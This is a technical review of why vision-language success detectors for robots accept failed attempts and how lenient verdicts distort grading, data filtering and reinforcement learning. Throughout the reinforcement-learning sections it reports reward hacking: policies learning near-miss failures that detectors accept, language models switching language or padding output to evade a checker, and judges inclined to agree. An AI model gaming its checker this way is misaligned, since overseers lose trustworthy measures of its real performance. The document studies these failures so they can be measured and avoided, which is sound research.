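Not all physical failures are hard to catch. Gemma-4-31B-it got its best FailBench result, 95% on 60 clips, on a source whose failures are all grasping, orientation and position errors. A person staged these errors, which may have made them larger and easier to see than accidental ones. The size of the visible difference may therefore matter more than whether an error is semantic or physical.

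### When success depends on contact

On the REASSEMBLE assembly tasks, which use small parts on a standard test board, the 13 FailBench detectors averaged 52%, barely above chance, and the best reached 60%. In later runs, Gemma-4-31B-it reached 61%, or 65% when the researchers blacked out the irrelevant part of the image. No detector came close to being reliable, but the highest accuracy is uncertain because this part of the benchmark contains only 64 failures and 60 successes. A score near 60% therefore has a margin of error of almost nine percentage points.

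Navasardyan and colleagues attribute these results to contact. A camera may barely show whether a peg is seated or resting on the edge of its hole. But the comparison does not isolate contact, because the failures come from eight kinds of action, including approaching, lifting and releasing a part. The researchers also suggest that the models may lack knowledge of this board or struggle with small objects in general.

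In a related simulation study, *How Visible Are Silent Manipulation Failures?*, Bedi (2026) examined how much of the evidence of failure each kind of sensor captures. Two robot arms either passed a cube between them or inserted a peg into a socket. Bedi varied the objects' starting positions and friction slightly so that some attempts failed for physical reasons. For each task, Bedi then kept 500 attempts that the robot's own simple check had marked as successes, but 48% of the cube attempts and 32% of the peg attempts had actually failed.

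Bedi trained two small classifiers, neither of them a VLM, to find these false successes. One used only the speeds of the arms' joints. The other used the object's horizontal position, vertical position and area in pixels in the final camera image.

| Task | False successes caught from joint speeds | False successes caught from the final image |
|---|---|---|
| Passing a cube | 97% | 99% |
| Inserting a peg | 65% | 94% |

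When the robot fails to pass the cube, the arm carries a different load, which changes how the joints move. A badly inserted peg affects the joints' movement less, so the camera matters more. Bedi points out that even the joint results are probably too optimistic. They depend on differences of about one part in a thousand, which the noise in a real robot's sensors would hide. The scripted controller also steered towards the peg's true position, so the arm's path contained information that another controller's path might not.

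The image classifier caught about 45 of the 48 failed insertions in the test set using only three numbers from one image, which shows that visible failures can be easy to detect. If a VLM missed such failures, it would not be because the image lacked the necessary information. But this was an easy version of the problem, with a fixed camera, an object that a program could pick out by colour, and a classifier trained on that one task. The failed pegs also ended up away from the socket, and a peg that enters its hole and stops a millimetre short would be much harder to see. The study covers only two tasks and one random seed, so it can't establish how subtle a failure can be before this method misses it.

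### The decisive detail can be very small

According to Navasardyan and colleagues, an image of the whole workspace may show whether a peg is seated or a gripper is closed in only a few dozen pixels. Guardian works with images of 448 by 448 pixels, in which 40 pixels are about one in 5,000. A model could therefore describe the rest of the image correctly and still get the outcome wrong.

This explanation has more experimental support than the others, because researchers have changed the images and measured the effect. Cropping the image to the relevant region raised the score of FailBench's best detector by 2.3 percentage points on average. Enlarging the crop did not help further, and blacking out the surroundings worked almost as well as cropping. These results suggest that irrelevant detail is part of the problem, not just low resolution.

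Pacaud and colleagues found a larger effect when they changed how their model received images from several cameras. Accuracy on completed steps was 74% when they combined all the images into one grid and 83% when the model processed each image separately, which preserves more detail. With a single camera, the same change raised accuracy only from 69% to 72%. These are overall accuracies, so they don't show whether the model accepted fewer failures or rejected fewer successes.

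An annotator reviewed 300 examples of Guardian's written reasoning, 100 from each of three real-world test sets, to find where it first went wrong. When the final answer was wrong, the first error was usually in the description of the images (75% of wrong answers in one set, 68% in another and 93% in the third). In the remaining cases, Guardian described the images correctly but drew the wrong conclusion. Its final answer always matched the conclusion of its written reasoning.

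Those percentages rest on few cases. At Guardian's published accuracies, 100 examples would contain only about 15 to 20 errors, including false rejections and mistakes about plans. A lack of visible detail also doesn't explain every wrong description. It may explain the seated peg and perhaps the half-turned bolt, but an apple in a bowl is not a tiny feature, and neither is a bowl that is upside down for the whole recording.

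### The instruction can suggest the answer

The task description that accompanies a recording may lead a model to report what should have happened instead of what did. Memmel and colleagues call this confirmation bias, after the human tendency to look for evidence that fits an existing belief.

In an April 2026 test, GPT-5.3 was given a video of a robot folding a shirt and asked to provide rewards over time for "this video of a robot 'unfolding the shirt'". The model did not point out the mismatch. It wrote a short program that measured how much the pixels changed from one frame to the next and used that as the reward. Any movement would therefore earn a reward, whether the robot was folding the shirt, unfolding it or knocking it off the table.

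The example shows that the model failed to check the task, but it is weaker evidence that the instruction misled the model. The program doesn't use the instruction, so it would give the same rewards for "fold the shirt". The request also stated as fact that the robot was unfolding the shirt, whereas a success detector usually gets a more neutral question, such as whether the robot succeeded. The example is also only one response from one model.

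The researchers also paired videos of many tasks with the instructions for other tasks. A good reward model should give high scores only to the correct pairs. Models trained on robot data mostly did this, but methods that prompted an ordinary VLM without special training often gave substantial rewards to mismatched pairs, so the problem is not limited to one shirt. These models may have treated the instruction as a description of the video, or they may have rewarded any video in which a robot appeared to do something competently. Showing a model the same failed attempt with a neutral question and with a leading one would help to distinguish these explanations.

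The instruction does not seem to be the only cause, since hiding it is not enough to solve the problem. Memmel and colleagues found that having the model describe the video without knowing the task made the rewards less accurate, because the descriptions left out important objects. This method helped only when the model also received a list of the objects in the scene.

The invented drawer pull supports the same explanation. Lee and colleagues report a prompt that asked only for a detailed description of the video and did not name the task, but Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5 still described a successful grasp and pull. They suggest that the model filled in a typical sequence of events from incomplete visual evidence. A gripper moving towards a handle usually goes on to grasp it, so the scene alone can suggest success.

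The instruction probably contributes to some false acceptances, given the results for mismatched pairs. But a model can also report a success that didn't happen when it is given no instruction.

### Success as the default answer

Another explanation is that when the evidence is unclear, a model may answer "yes" unless it finds proof of failure, instead of requiring proof of success. Navasardyan and colleagues think Gemma-4-31B-it often does this. In one case the robot had failed to stack some objects, and the model's reasoning ended with "Is there any reason to believe it failed? No." The toy at the mouth of the drawer fits the same pattern.

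This differs from failing to see the relevant detail. In the drawer example, the model identified exactly what was uncertain, so a sharper image might not have changed its verdict. Navasardyan and colleagues report that the model often makes this kind of error, whereas Pacaud and colleagues traced most of Guardian's errors to bad descriptions of the images. The models may differ. Guardian was trained partly on worked examples in which a description of the images came before the verdict, which could make description errors more prominent.

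Across all of FailBench, Gemma-4-31B-it appears to reject successes more often than it accepts failures. This counts against the explanation, because a model that generally assumed success should do the opposite. The model may assume success only for certain kinds of attempt. The evidence shows that one model reasons this way, but not that this reasoning causes most false acceptances.

Software agents provide some further evidence. In one example from Andrade and colleagues, an agent was asked to buy the cheapest product of a certain kind. It searched for the product and added the first result to the basket. The judge accepted the attempt, although the agent never sorted the products by price or checked out. In a more extreme case, the judge accepted an answer that nothing in the agent's recorded steps supported. In their written reasoning, the judges often justified the agent's mistakes.

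The models seem to know what the task requires but not to apply that knowledge when they judge an attempt. They generally gave sensible answers when asked, before seeing the agent's work, what a good attempt would involve. They also rarely used the "uncertain" label, which fits the idea that they accept attempts when the evidence is unclear.

On FailBench, Gemma-4-31B-it wrote more reasoning when its answer was wrong (1,868 characters on average) than when it was right (1,464). Navasardyan and colleagues conclude that these errors do not come from reasoning too little about the difficult cases, and that more reasoning does not reduce the bias.

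The first conclusion is reasonable, but the data do not establish the second. Difficult attempts probably lead to both longer reasoning and more errors, so the comparison cannot show what would happen if the model reasoned longer about the same attempt. The wrong answers also include successful attempts that the model rejected.

Results from software agents suggest that extra reasoning can make judges less lenient, though they still accept many failed attempts. In tests by Andrade and colleagues, turning on Gemini 2.5 Flash's reasoning mode raised the share of failed attempts it caught from 55% to 64%, while its recall on successes fell only from 94% to 92%. For the largest Qwen3 model, the share of failures caught rose only from 51% to 53%.

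### Robot data contain few failures

Most large robot datasets consist of demonstrations, because their main purpose is to teach robots by example. A success detector trained on them would have few failed attempts to learn from, so it could get most of its training examples right by always predicting success.

Lee and colleagues tested this directly. Their main source of videos was Open X-Embodiment, a collection of about a million robot demonstrations, and they gave every original demonstration they used the top score of 5. A smaller source, RoboArena, contained both successes and natural failures. They trained a four-billion-parameter model on both sources, with and without artificial failures added to the demonstrations. The table shows the average distance between the model's score and the correct one on the five-point scale, so lower is better.

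| Model | Error on the whole benchmark | Error on RoboArena |
|---|---|---|
| Before training on robot data | 1.03 | 0.93 |
| Trained without the added failures | 1.45 | 0.80 |
| Trained with the added failures | 0.85 | 0.81 |

Training without the added failures made the model worse overall, though it improved on RoboArena, the one source for which the training data included real failures. These errors don't show whether the scores were too high or too low. But for most of the robots, the training data contained only perfect scores, so the model very likely learned to score too high.

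This is good evidence that a detector trained on robot data can be unreliable if the data lacks failures. It is much weaker evidence about general-purpose models such as Gemini or GPT, whose training data is enormous and presumably includes only a small share of robot demonstrations. Ordinary videos may also show more completed actions than failed ones, which could explain why a model predicts that a hand near a handle will pull it. This explanation is plausible, but nobody has shown that it holds for these detectors.

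RoboFAC-7B and ViFailback-8B, both trained on robot failures, reject nearly everything, which fits the idea that detectors learn to give the most common answer in their training data. But the balance of successes and failures is not the only thing that matters, because Guardian, which Pacaud and colleagues trained on a balanced set, still accepted roughly two-thirds of the failures in FailBench. The artificial failures in its training set may not have resembled FailBench's accidental ones closely enough for it to recognise them.

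### Human feedback may encourage agreement

Developers usually refine a general-purpose model with human feedback. People rate or compare its answers, and training makes the preferred kinds more likely. If people prefer answers that agree with them, the model may learn to agree even when the user is wrong. A detector with this tendency might treat an instruction as the user's claim about what happened and agree with it.

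Memmel and colleagues present this as the cause of GPT-5.3's response to the shirt video, but they support the claim with earlier research on language models rather than their own experiment. Andrade and colleagues are more cautious, naming human feedback as one possible source of agreement bias and suggesting another in pretraining, the first stage of training, in which a model learns from large amounts of text. How a fact appears in that text can affect whether the model can use it later. This would fit their finding that judges have information about what a good attempt looks like but fail to apply it.

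Neither study tests these causes. A direct test would compare how often one model accepts the same failed attempts before and after its training on human feedback. Comparing different finished models can't isolate the effect of that training, because they differ in many other ways. All 14 judges in Andrade and colleagues' study leaned towards acceptance, which is consistent with a cause in their common training methods but doesn't identify which one.

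The set-up of that study also makes simple flattery a less obvious explanation. The judges received the task, screenshots and a record of the agent's actions, but not the agent's own commentary, so they had no claim of success to agree with. Any hint that success was the desired answer could only have come from the request itself. The link between human feedback and lenient robot detectors is still a conjecture.

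### Similarity scores can miss order and negation

One explanation applies to a different and mostly older kind of reward model, which does not answer questions at all. It converts the video into one list of numbers and the instruction into another. These lists are called embeddings, and training places matching videos and texts close together. The reward is usually their cosine similarity:

similarity = (**v** · **t**) / (|**v**| |**t**|)

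Here **v** is the video embedding and **t** is the text embedding. The result is 1 if the two vectors point in the same direction and 0 if they are at right angles.

A simplified case shows how this can reward the wrong thing. Suppose an instruction has two steps, such as switching off a machine and then repairing it. The steps have embeddings **a** and **b**, which are equal in length and at right angles to each other, and the model represents the whole instruction as **a** + **b**. A video that shows only the first step has the embedding **a**, and its similarity to the instruction is 1/√2, so the robot would get about 71% of the maximum reward. A video that shows both steps in the wrong order has the embedding **b** + **a**, which is the same as **a** + **b**, so the robot would get the full reward.

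In *The Dark Side of Rich Rewards*, Huang, Liu and colleagues (2024) found similar errors in real models, which do not simply add steps together. The researchers tested reward models based on CLIP, which matches images with text, and X-CLIP, which does the same for video. They took recordings from three game environments, paired each with its correct instruction, and changed one side of the pair so that the recording no longer fulfilled the instruction. They reversed the recording, put "do not" in front of the instruction, swapped the order of two steps, or cut a step out. The models still gave many of these altered pairs high scores.

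Experiments have therefore shown that these models are insensitive to order and negation, but the finding may not extend to current robot detectors. Huang and colleagues worked with games, and CLIP and X-CLIP compress a whole instruction into a single embedding. A VLM that answers questions processes the words of the instruction together with the images, so it can in principle connect "not" or "below" with the right part of the scene. Guardian's mistake with the pot and the burner shows that such a model can still get a spatial relation wrong, but one example can't show whether it misread the word or the image.

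## What happens when a lenient detector trains, filters or grades a robot?

The harm a lenient detector does depends on how people use its verdicts. When it grades policies, false acceptances inflate the scores, and the weakest policies gain the most. When it supplies the reward for training, a policy can learn to fail in ways the detector accepts.

### Grading: the reported success rate

Suppose a policy truly succeeds in a share *s* of its attempts. The detector accepts most of the successes and also accepts the failures it doesn't catch, so:

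reported success = success recall × *s* + (1 − failure recall) × (1 − *s*)

With the recalls from the earlier drawer example, 0.95 for successes and 0.50 for failures, this becomes 0.50 + 0.45*s*.

| True success rate | Reported success rate | Accepted attempts that are real successes |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 50% | 0% |
| 10% | 54.5% | 17% |
| 30% | 63.5% | 45% |
| 60% | 77% | 74% |
| 90% | 90.5% | 94% |

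A robot that never succeeds would still score 50%. The inflation shrinks as the policy improves, because there are fewer failures to accept.

The detector also shrinks the gap between policies. A real gap of 20 percentage points between the 10% and 30% policies becomes a reported gap of 9 points, and telling the two apart takes roughly eight times as many attempts. The detector multiplies the real gap by 0.45, which is its success recall plus its failure recall minus 1. Statisticians call this quantity Youden's *J*, and it also equals twice the balanced accuracy minus 1. *Rate or Fate?* (2026), a study of training with unreliable checkers, uses it to measure how far a checker is from random guessing. For Gemini 3 Flash, the best detector on FailBench, the recalls estimated earlier (85% and 63%) give a *J* of 0.48. It would report the 10% policy at about 42% and the 30% policy at about 51%.

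The detector ranks policies in the correct order if *J* is above zero and both recalls are the same for every policy, although chance can still reorder close scores when there are few attempts. If *J* is zero, every policy gets the same expected score, and if *J* is negative, the ranking is reversed.

The detector may not catch the same share of each policy's failures, and a large enough difference can reverse the ranking. If it still catches 50% of failures from the policy that succeeds 30% of the time, but fewer than 40% from the one that succeeds 10% of the time, the worse policy gets the higher score. This could happen if the worse policy usually stops just short of the goal while the better one fails by dropping things on the floor. It could also happen if one of the policies was trained on the same detector's verdicts.

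Failures by stronger systems are often harder to catch, which can exaggerate a better policy's lead. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026) reviewed 58 studies of errors in the automatic checkers used to train language models. In one, a checker's failure recall fell from 0.68 to 0.17 as the model producing the answers became stronger. If a robot success detector's failure recall fell by the same amount between policies with true success rates of 10% and 30%, and its success recall stayed at 0.95, the reported rates would be 38% and 87%. The better policy would still rank first, but its lead would appear to be 49 percentage points instead of 20.

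Andrade and colleagues measured how much judges of software agents inflate the overall success rate. When the judge could choose only "success" or "failure", it gave a success rate of about 72%, while the true rate was 57%.

Anyone who knows both recalls can rearrange the formula to recover the true rate:

*s* = (reported success + failure recall − 1) / *J*

The correction is sensitive to errors in the recalls, though. If the detector catches 45% of failures by the policy that succeeds 30% of the time, but the evaluator assumes it catches 50%, the corrected success rate is 38% instead of 30%. The evaluator therefore has to measure the recalls on labelled attempts by the policy under evaluation, or by one that fails in similar ways.

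### Filtering: what enters the training set

The last column of the table matters when accepted attempts become training data. Filtering works worst for weak policies, which need it most. For the 10% policy, filtering raises the share of real successes from 10% to only 17%, so a policy that imitates the accepted attempts would still be copying mostly failures.

Balanced accuracy doesn't show this problem, because it stays the same when the recalls for successes and failures are swapped. From 100 attempts by a policy that succeeds 10% of the time, the lenient detector keeps about 54, of which 9 or 10 are successes. The strict detector, which accepts 50% of successes and 5% of failures, keeps about 10, of which 5 are successes. It wastes robot time by discarding half the successful attempts, but about 53% of the attempts in its training set are successes.

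Memmel and colleagues provide some evidence that a poor filter can be worse than none. They recorded 150 demonstrations of a two-armed robot taking a particular book from a row and putting it on a table. All eventually succeeded, but 100 included wasted steps, such as pulling out the wrong book first. They then trained policies on the 35% of movements that a reward model scored as most useful. Two reward models, Robometer and TOPReward, gave similar scores to useful and wasted movements, and the resulting policies did poorly. A policy trained on all the data was competitive but slow. Filtering with their own method, D&A, produced a policy that finished in about 19 seconds when it succeeded, compared with 28 seconds for the policy trained on all the data.

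Every demonstration ended in success, so this experiment tests whether a reward model recognises wasted steps, a related but different problem from accepting failed end states. The data in another of their experiments did include failures, such as dropping a book or putting it in the wrong box, and D&A's scores again led to the best policy.

### Why training can make the errors worse

Random errors do limited damage in reinforcement learning. If a detector accepts 95% of successes and half of all failures at random, success earns an average reward of 0.95 and each kind of failure earns 0.50. Success is still the best strategy, but the policy learns more slowly because the difference in reward is smaller.

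A real detector's errors depend on what is in the scene. Suppose one accepts 95% of toys inside the drawer, 80% of toys held above it, and nothing else. Now compare two policies:

| Policy | What it achieves | Average reward | True success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tries to put the toy in | Toy inside in 30% of attempts, on the table in the rest | 0.285 | 30% |
| Stops above the drawer | Toy held above in 90% of attempts | 0.72 | 0% |

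With the lenient detector, training favours the policy that never succeeds. A strict detector that accepts no failures but misses half of the real successes would give that policy an average reward of 0 and the other policy 0.15. The reward is weaker, but it still favours putting the toy in the drawer.

Testing the lenient detector beforehand might not reveal the danger. Its failure recall is 100% on attempts by the policy that tries to put the toy in the drawer, because all of those failures end on the table, but only 28% on attempts by the policy that stops above the drawer. Recall falls because training has moved the robot towards failures that the same detector accepts.

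In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) tested this asymmetry with language models that learned to do sums with decimals. They built a perfect checker and then deliberately added errors to it. With the perfect checker, the models' share of correct answers rose from about 20% to about 90%.

In the most extreme test of false rejection, the checker rejected every correct answer written in English, which was nearly all of them at first. Training took longer but still worked. One model learned to answer in Chinese, and the other inserted repetitive words that kept the language detection program from identifying its answers as English.

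False acceptances did lasting harm. When the checker accepted answers close to the right number, the models learned to produce close answers, and by about step 50 it was accepting nearly every wrong answer. Almost all answers then earned the same reward, which left the models little to learn from, and their accuracy stalled below the level reached with the perfect checker. Another checker, which accepted near-correct answers on only one side of the right number, made fewer errors at the start but led to worse results.

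Egashira and colleagues found that the outcome of training depends on how often the rewarded behaviour appears at the start and whether it tends to accompany correct answers. When they rewarded any answer containing the word "python", the models wrote code-like text with made-up results, and accuracy fell almost to zero. Near misses in robot tasks, such as holding a toy above a drawer instead of putting it in, are more like almost-right answers in arithmetic. They are usually common early in training and lie on the way to success, so the finding suggests that rewarding them should more often stall a policy's progress than destroy skills it already has.

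The difference between false acceptances and false rejections is much smaller when the errors are random. Gupta and Joshi cite an experiment from *Rate or Fate?* in which models learned to write programs from feedback with random errors (*J* = 0.3). The final score was 16.0 when most errors were false rejections, 14.6 when most were false acceptances, and 20.8 when there were no errors. Most of the danger therefore seems to come from errors that a policy can learn to trigger.

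### An early comparison in games

Huang and colleagues made a similar comparison in 2024 with agents in three games. They used the games' true subgoals to build two faulty reward models. One left out the reward for some subgoals. The other rewarded every subgoal but also gave a small reward of 0.1 the first time the agent reached certain irrelevant places. The unearned rewards lowered the agents' final scores more than the missing ones did.

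The amounts of error are hard to compare because the researchers removed a percentage of the subgoals in one case and covered a percentage of the map in the other. They also warn that their games offer very few rewards, which may exaggerate the harm from false ones.

Their less artificial experiments used real reward models, which gave agents extra rewards based on the similarity scores described in the previous section. In all three games, agents that received these rewards scored lower than agents that had only the game's own rare rewards. In Montezuma's Revenge, an adventure game in which the first task is to fetch a key, agents even collected rewards for falling off cliffs.

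### Robots trained on a detector's verdicts

Gumbsch, Barcellona and colleagues (2026), in *From Demonstrations to Rewards*, recorded a clear case of reward hacking in Assemble-Nut, a simulated robot task. The only reward was a VLM's verdict on whether the robot had succeeded. The VLM often answered "yes" when the robot had only picked up the nut. Over five training runs, the reward rose while true success stayed at zero.

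The researchers then used Demo2Reward, a method that tests the VLM's instruction on a few demonstrations and rewrites it. In another simulated task, putting a can in its place, they measured the VLM's verdicts on partial and complete clips from three demonstrations.

| Instruction given to the VLM | Unfinished clips accepted | Finished clips accepted | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 26.1% | 100% | 87% |
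| Rewritten | 0% | 68.8% | 84% |

The rewritten instruction made the VLM miss nearly a third of the successes and slightly lowered its balanced accuracy, but the policies trained with it did better. A developer who chose between the two instructions by balanced accuracy would have picked the worse one for training. The rates are probably optimistic, because the researchers chose the new wording using the same three demonstrations, and a demonstration cut short differs from a real failure.

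The method also helped a real robot learn to put a lid on a pot. After about 100 episodes, its success rate was about 20% higher than with the original instruction and comparable to the rate with a hand-written test for success.

Lee and colleagues trained a real robot arm on the two tasks in which Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5 had described events that never happened. They compared Gemini's scores with rewards from a person and from RoboReward 8B, their own model trained on robot data. The table shows success rates over 20 trials.

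| Source of the reward | Moving the toy monkey | Opening the drawer |
|---|---|---|
| None (before training) | 5% | 10% |
| Person | 75% | 90% |
| RoboReward 8B | 50% | 80% |
| Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5 | 10% | 45% |

With 20 trials per cell, the gap between RoboReward and Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5 is probably real on both tasks, but the gap between RoboReward and the person could be due to chance. Repeated trials also don't measure how much the outcome would vary if the researchers ran the training again.

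The table also can't show how much of Gemini's poor result comes from false acceptances. The model's errors on these tasks, described earlier, included both failures scored too high and a success scored too low. In separate simulations, Lee and colleagues found that more accurate reward models led to better policies, with a correlation of 0.83. Their measure of accuracy doesn't separate the two kinds of error either.

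RoboReward appears to reject most successful attempts on FailBench, yet it has worked as a training reward, which fits the idea that strictness does less harm in training. But Gumbsch and colleagues could not train a successful policy with it in four simulated tasks, where even rewards based on the true outcome produced peak success rates of only about 60% to 80%.

The largest difference comes from Memmel and colleagues' task of putting the fruit in a bowl. The robot's initial policy kept picking up an ice cream cone and succeeded only 10% of the time. With rewards from D&A, which scored the banana high and the cone zero, it reached 100% in about 90 minutes. TOPReward scored both highly, which did little to steer the robot away from the cone, and its success rate after training was 5%.

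This result comes from one task, chosen because the robot consistently made the same mistake at the start. D&A also used Gemini 3 Flash, while TOPReward used a much smaller Qwen model. The result shows how important it is for the reward to distinguish the right object from the wrong one, but not how much of the improvement comes from D&A's method.

### Retrying until the detector says "yes"

Suppose the 30% policy repeats the task until the detector accepts an attempt, the scene resets each time, and attempts are independent. With a perfect detector, the robot would always succeed eventually. With the lenient detector, it stops after 1.6 attempts on average and has really succeeded only 45% of the time, the same share as in the earlier table. Allowing more attempts cannot raise that share, because the robot stops as soon as the detector accepts a failure. With the two recalls swapped, the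 robot takes 5.4 attempts on average but really succeeds 81% of the time.

Andrade and colleagues tested a related use in a simulated task called tool hang, in which a robot inserts a hook into a base and then hangs a wrench on the hook. Every 20 steps, a VLM compared the current scene with the starting scene, and if the robot seemed to be off track, the policy replanned its next movements. They tried both an ordinary prompt and their self-grounded method, in which the model first describes what good performance looks like.

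| Setup | At least one part completed | Both parts completed |
|---|---|---|
| Policy alone | 68% | 24% |
| With the ordinary verifier | 78% | 16% |
| With the self-grounded verifier | 72% | 32% |

The ordinary verifier helped the robot complete the first part of the task but made it less likely to finish, as one would expect from a detector that accepts half-finished tasks. But each row covers only 50 attempts, with 12, 8 and 16 full successes, so these differences could be due to chance.

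The explanation is also uncertain. Andrade and colleagues attribute the poor result to a shortage of new plans, yet they report 89 with the ordinary verifier and 88 for the policy alone. A shortage might explain why the verifier didn't help, but not why the robot did worse with it than without it.

Their larger experiment with software agents shows a similar benefit from a stricter verifier. On simulated websites, the ordinary verifier raised an agent's success rate only from 45% to 46%, while the self-grounded one raised it to 54%. The stricter verifier wrongly rejected successes in 7.4% of the tasks, but the agent usually recovered, and a success turned into a failure in only 0.8% of the tasks. False rejections may do more harm with a robot, because a second attempt can knock over an object it had already placed correctly.

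### When a faulty reward does little harm

The strongest evidence against a general rule comes from programming. In *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, Zhang (2026) trained small language models to write short programs and rewarded any program that passed a set of tests. One group was graded with the original tests, about three per task, which let some wrong programs through. The other was graded on the same tasks with about 105 harder tests per task. Zhang fixed the main comparison and the criterion for a harmful effect before seeing the results.

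These false acceptances were systematic, because a wrong program that passed the weak tests once would pass them every time. Programs earned 8.4 percentage points more reward under the weak tests than under the harder ones. But on new tasks, models trained with the harder tests scored only 0.2 points higher, with an upper confidence limit of 0.75 points. The share of rewarded programs that were wrong did not grow significantly during training. In two other model families, the difference on new tasks was also within the limit Zhang had set in advance.

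Nearly half of the wrongly accepted programs in the main experiment contained real errors, so overly strict hard tests don't fully explain the result. The untrained models already produced the same kinds of wrong output, and training seems to have preserved these mistakes rather than made them more frequent. One reason is that a correct program and a wrong one earn the same reward if both pass, so training doesn't favor the wrong one when a model's attempts include both.

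Zhang limits the conclusion to models with 1 to 1.5 billion parameters trained for 400 steps. Larger models or longer training might exploit more of the gaps. Gupta and Joshi also describe much worse outcomes when the checker is a language model, which resembles a VLM success detector more closely than a fixed set of tests does. In one case, 94% of a model's outputs became the phrase "Thought Process:", which its judge tended to accept.

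*Wrong the Same Way* (Li, Pandey and Chen, 2026) suggests a reason for the conflicting results. The researchers trained a very small language model on 64 multiplication questions, using a checker that always accepted the right answer and one wrong answer per question. This kept the checker's error rate constant while they varied how many questions shared the same wrong answer.

Before training, about 13% of the model's accepted answers were wrong. When each wrong answer was accepted on only one question, the figure fell to 2.5%, because training on the other 63 questions discouraged that answer. When the same wrong answer was accepted on every question, nothing discouraged it, and the figure averaged 16% across ten runs. Those runs ranged from 2% to 56%, so the increase over 13% is uncertain. But at three times the learning rate, the figure rose substantially in all ten runs.

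Zhang's wrong programs are mostly specific to one task, so training on the other tasks does little to encourage them. But if a robot practises only one task and the detector accepts a toy held above the drawer, the detector will probably accept it in every episode, and no other task will train the robot to let go. By this reasoning, training on many tasks would protect a robot from an error that affects only one of them, but not from a detector that never checks whether the gripper has released the object. None of the robot experiments described here varied how many tasks share an error, so this explanation is still a hypothesis for robots.

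## Can calibration or a higher threshold make a detector strict enough?

Raising the threshold for a "yes" makes a detector stricter without retraining, and calibration helps a developer decide how far to raise it. A higher threshold works well if the detector scores most successes above most near misses. If a toy held above the drawer scores as high as a toy inside it, no threshold can separate the two.

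### Reading a probability from the answer

A VLM chooses its answer by giving every token (a word or piece of a word) a probability. If "yes" gets 0.51 and "no" gets 0.49, the model will normally answer "yes", just as it would if "yes" got 0.99. Reading the probabilities instead of the answer preserves the difference between 0.51 and 0.99.

Guo, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *VLAW*, take the probability of the "yes" token and accept an attempt if it exceeds a chosen threshold. RoboJev-27B, the detector that Chen built, compares only "true" and "false", so its two probabilities always add up to 1. Under the formula given earlier for RoboJev, a threshold *t* amounts to a minimum gap between the raw scores of the two words:

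*z*₁ − *z*₀ > *T* × ln[*t* / (1 − *t*)]

With *T* = 0.9, a threshold of 0.5 requires a gap above 0, and a threshold of 0.8 requires a gap above 1.25. Changing *T* makes the probabilities more or less extreme but never changes a verdict at the 0.5 threshold. Platt scaling, another common calibration method, can also add a constant to the score, which does change verdicts.

A developer who can see only a model's text has to ask the model for a probability, or ask the same question several times and count how often it gives each answer. Chen had GPT-6 Astra and the other general-purpose chat models state a probability.

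### How high the threshold should be

Suppose the probabilities are calibrated, so that 80% of attempts scored 0.8 really succeeded. Accepting an attempt with probability *p* has an expected cost of (1 − *p*) × the cost of a false acceptance. Rejecting it has an expected cost of *p* × the cost of a false rejection. Accepting is cheaper when

*p* > cost of false acceptance / (cost of false acceptance + cost of false rejection)

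If a false acceptance is as bad as a false rejection, the threshold is 0.5. If it is four times as bad, the threshold is 0.8, and if it is nineteen times as bad, the threshold is 0.95.

The harm from each kind of error depends on how the verdict is used. When a robot can simply try again, a false rejection may waste only a minute. In reinforcement learning, a false acceptance can do far more harm than one bad label, because it encourages the policy to repeat the failure. That harm is hard to estimate in advance, so the formula is more useful for showing that 0.5 is probably too low than for finding the exact threshold.

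### The same score can mean different things

A calibrated probability also depends on how often the robot succeeds. Suppose a detector is calibrated on attempts of which half succeed. A score of 0.8 then corresponds to odds of 4 to 1, which means that this score is four times as common among successes as among failures. If the robot now succeeds in only a tenth of its attempts, the odds before anyone looks at the recording are 1 to 9:

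new odds = 4 × 1/9 = 0.44

new probability = 0.44 / 1.44 = 0.31

About seven in ten attempts with that score are now failures. To be 80% sure of a success, the developer would need a score of 0.973 on the old scale.

This calculation assumes that the mix of successes and failures has changed but that each kind still looks the same. During training, both the mix and the appearance usually change. As the policy improves, a threshold chosen for the early attempts becomes stricter than necessary, but it may become too lenient if the policy is learning to produce near misses.

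### What a threshold cannot fix

In the earlier example of four end states, the toy inside the drawer scored 0.97, the toy at the mouth 0.90 and the toy held above 0.70. A threshold of 0.95 removes both false acceptances and still accepts the real success. If the toy held above had scored 0.98, every threshold that rejected it would also have rejected the real success. Temperature scaling and Platt scaling stretch or shift the scores but keep them in the same order, so they can correct a bias towards acceptance but cannot fix a detector's wrong ranking of the attempts.

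AUROC measures how well a detector's scores rank successes above failures, so it gives a rough idea of how well the detector could do with a better threshold. The last two columns below are estimates that assume the scores of successes and failures follow bell curves of equal width. The other figures come from Chen's tests.

| Detector and robots | AUROC | Balanced accuracy at 0.5 | Best balanced accuracy (estimate) | Success recall if only 5% of failures pass (estimate) |
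|---|---|---|---|---|
| RoboJev-27B, SO-101 arms | 0.993 | 95.2% | 96% | 97% |
| RoboJev-27B, other robots | 0.890 | 78.2% | 81% | 54% |
| GPT-6 Astra, other robots | 0.862 | 77.8% | 78% | 46% |
| Robometer-4B, other robots | 0.818 | 59.8% | 74% | 36% |

Robometer-4B seems to lose about 14 points because its threshold is badly placed, so moving the threshold should help a good deal. RoboJev-27B and GPT-6 Astra would gain little balanced accuracy from a different threshold. A higher threshold could make either of them very strict on unfamiliar robots, but it would also reject roughly half of the successes.

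### Calibration on an unfamiliar robot

RoboJev-27B also shows that calibration can fail when the robot changes. Chen started from JEV-27B-VL, an open model with a similar two-word readout, and trained it further on 52,598 recorded attempts without changing the part that processes images. For some of the data, the training penalised the model for moving too far from its original probabilities. A version trained without this penalty had an AUROC of only 0.847 on unfamiliar robots, though each version was trained just once.

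On the familiar SO-101 arms, the extra training raised balanced accuracy from 88.1% to 95.2%, but AUROC rose only from 0.979 to 0.993. By the bell-curve estimate, the original model's ranking was already good enough for about 92% balanced accuracy with a well-chosen threshold, so much of the gain may have come from probabilities better suited to the 0.5 threshold. The extra training did not help on other robots, where AUROC was 0.890, compared with 0.900 for the original model on the same images. That difference is small enough to be chance.

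Chen measured calibration by sorting the predictions into ten bands and comparing the average probability in each band with the share of attempts that succeeded. The average gap was 0.032 on the SO-101 arms and 0.148 on the other robots. The probabilities for the other robots were often too low, so raising the threshold as a precaution would have made the detector reject even more successes.

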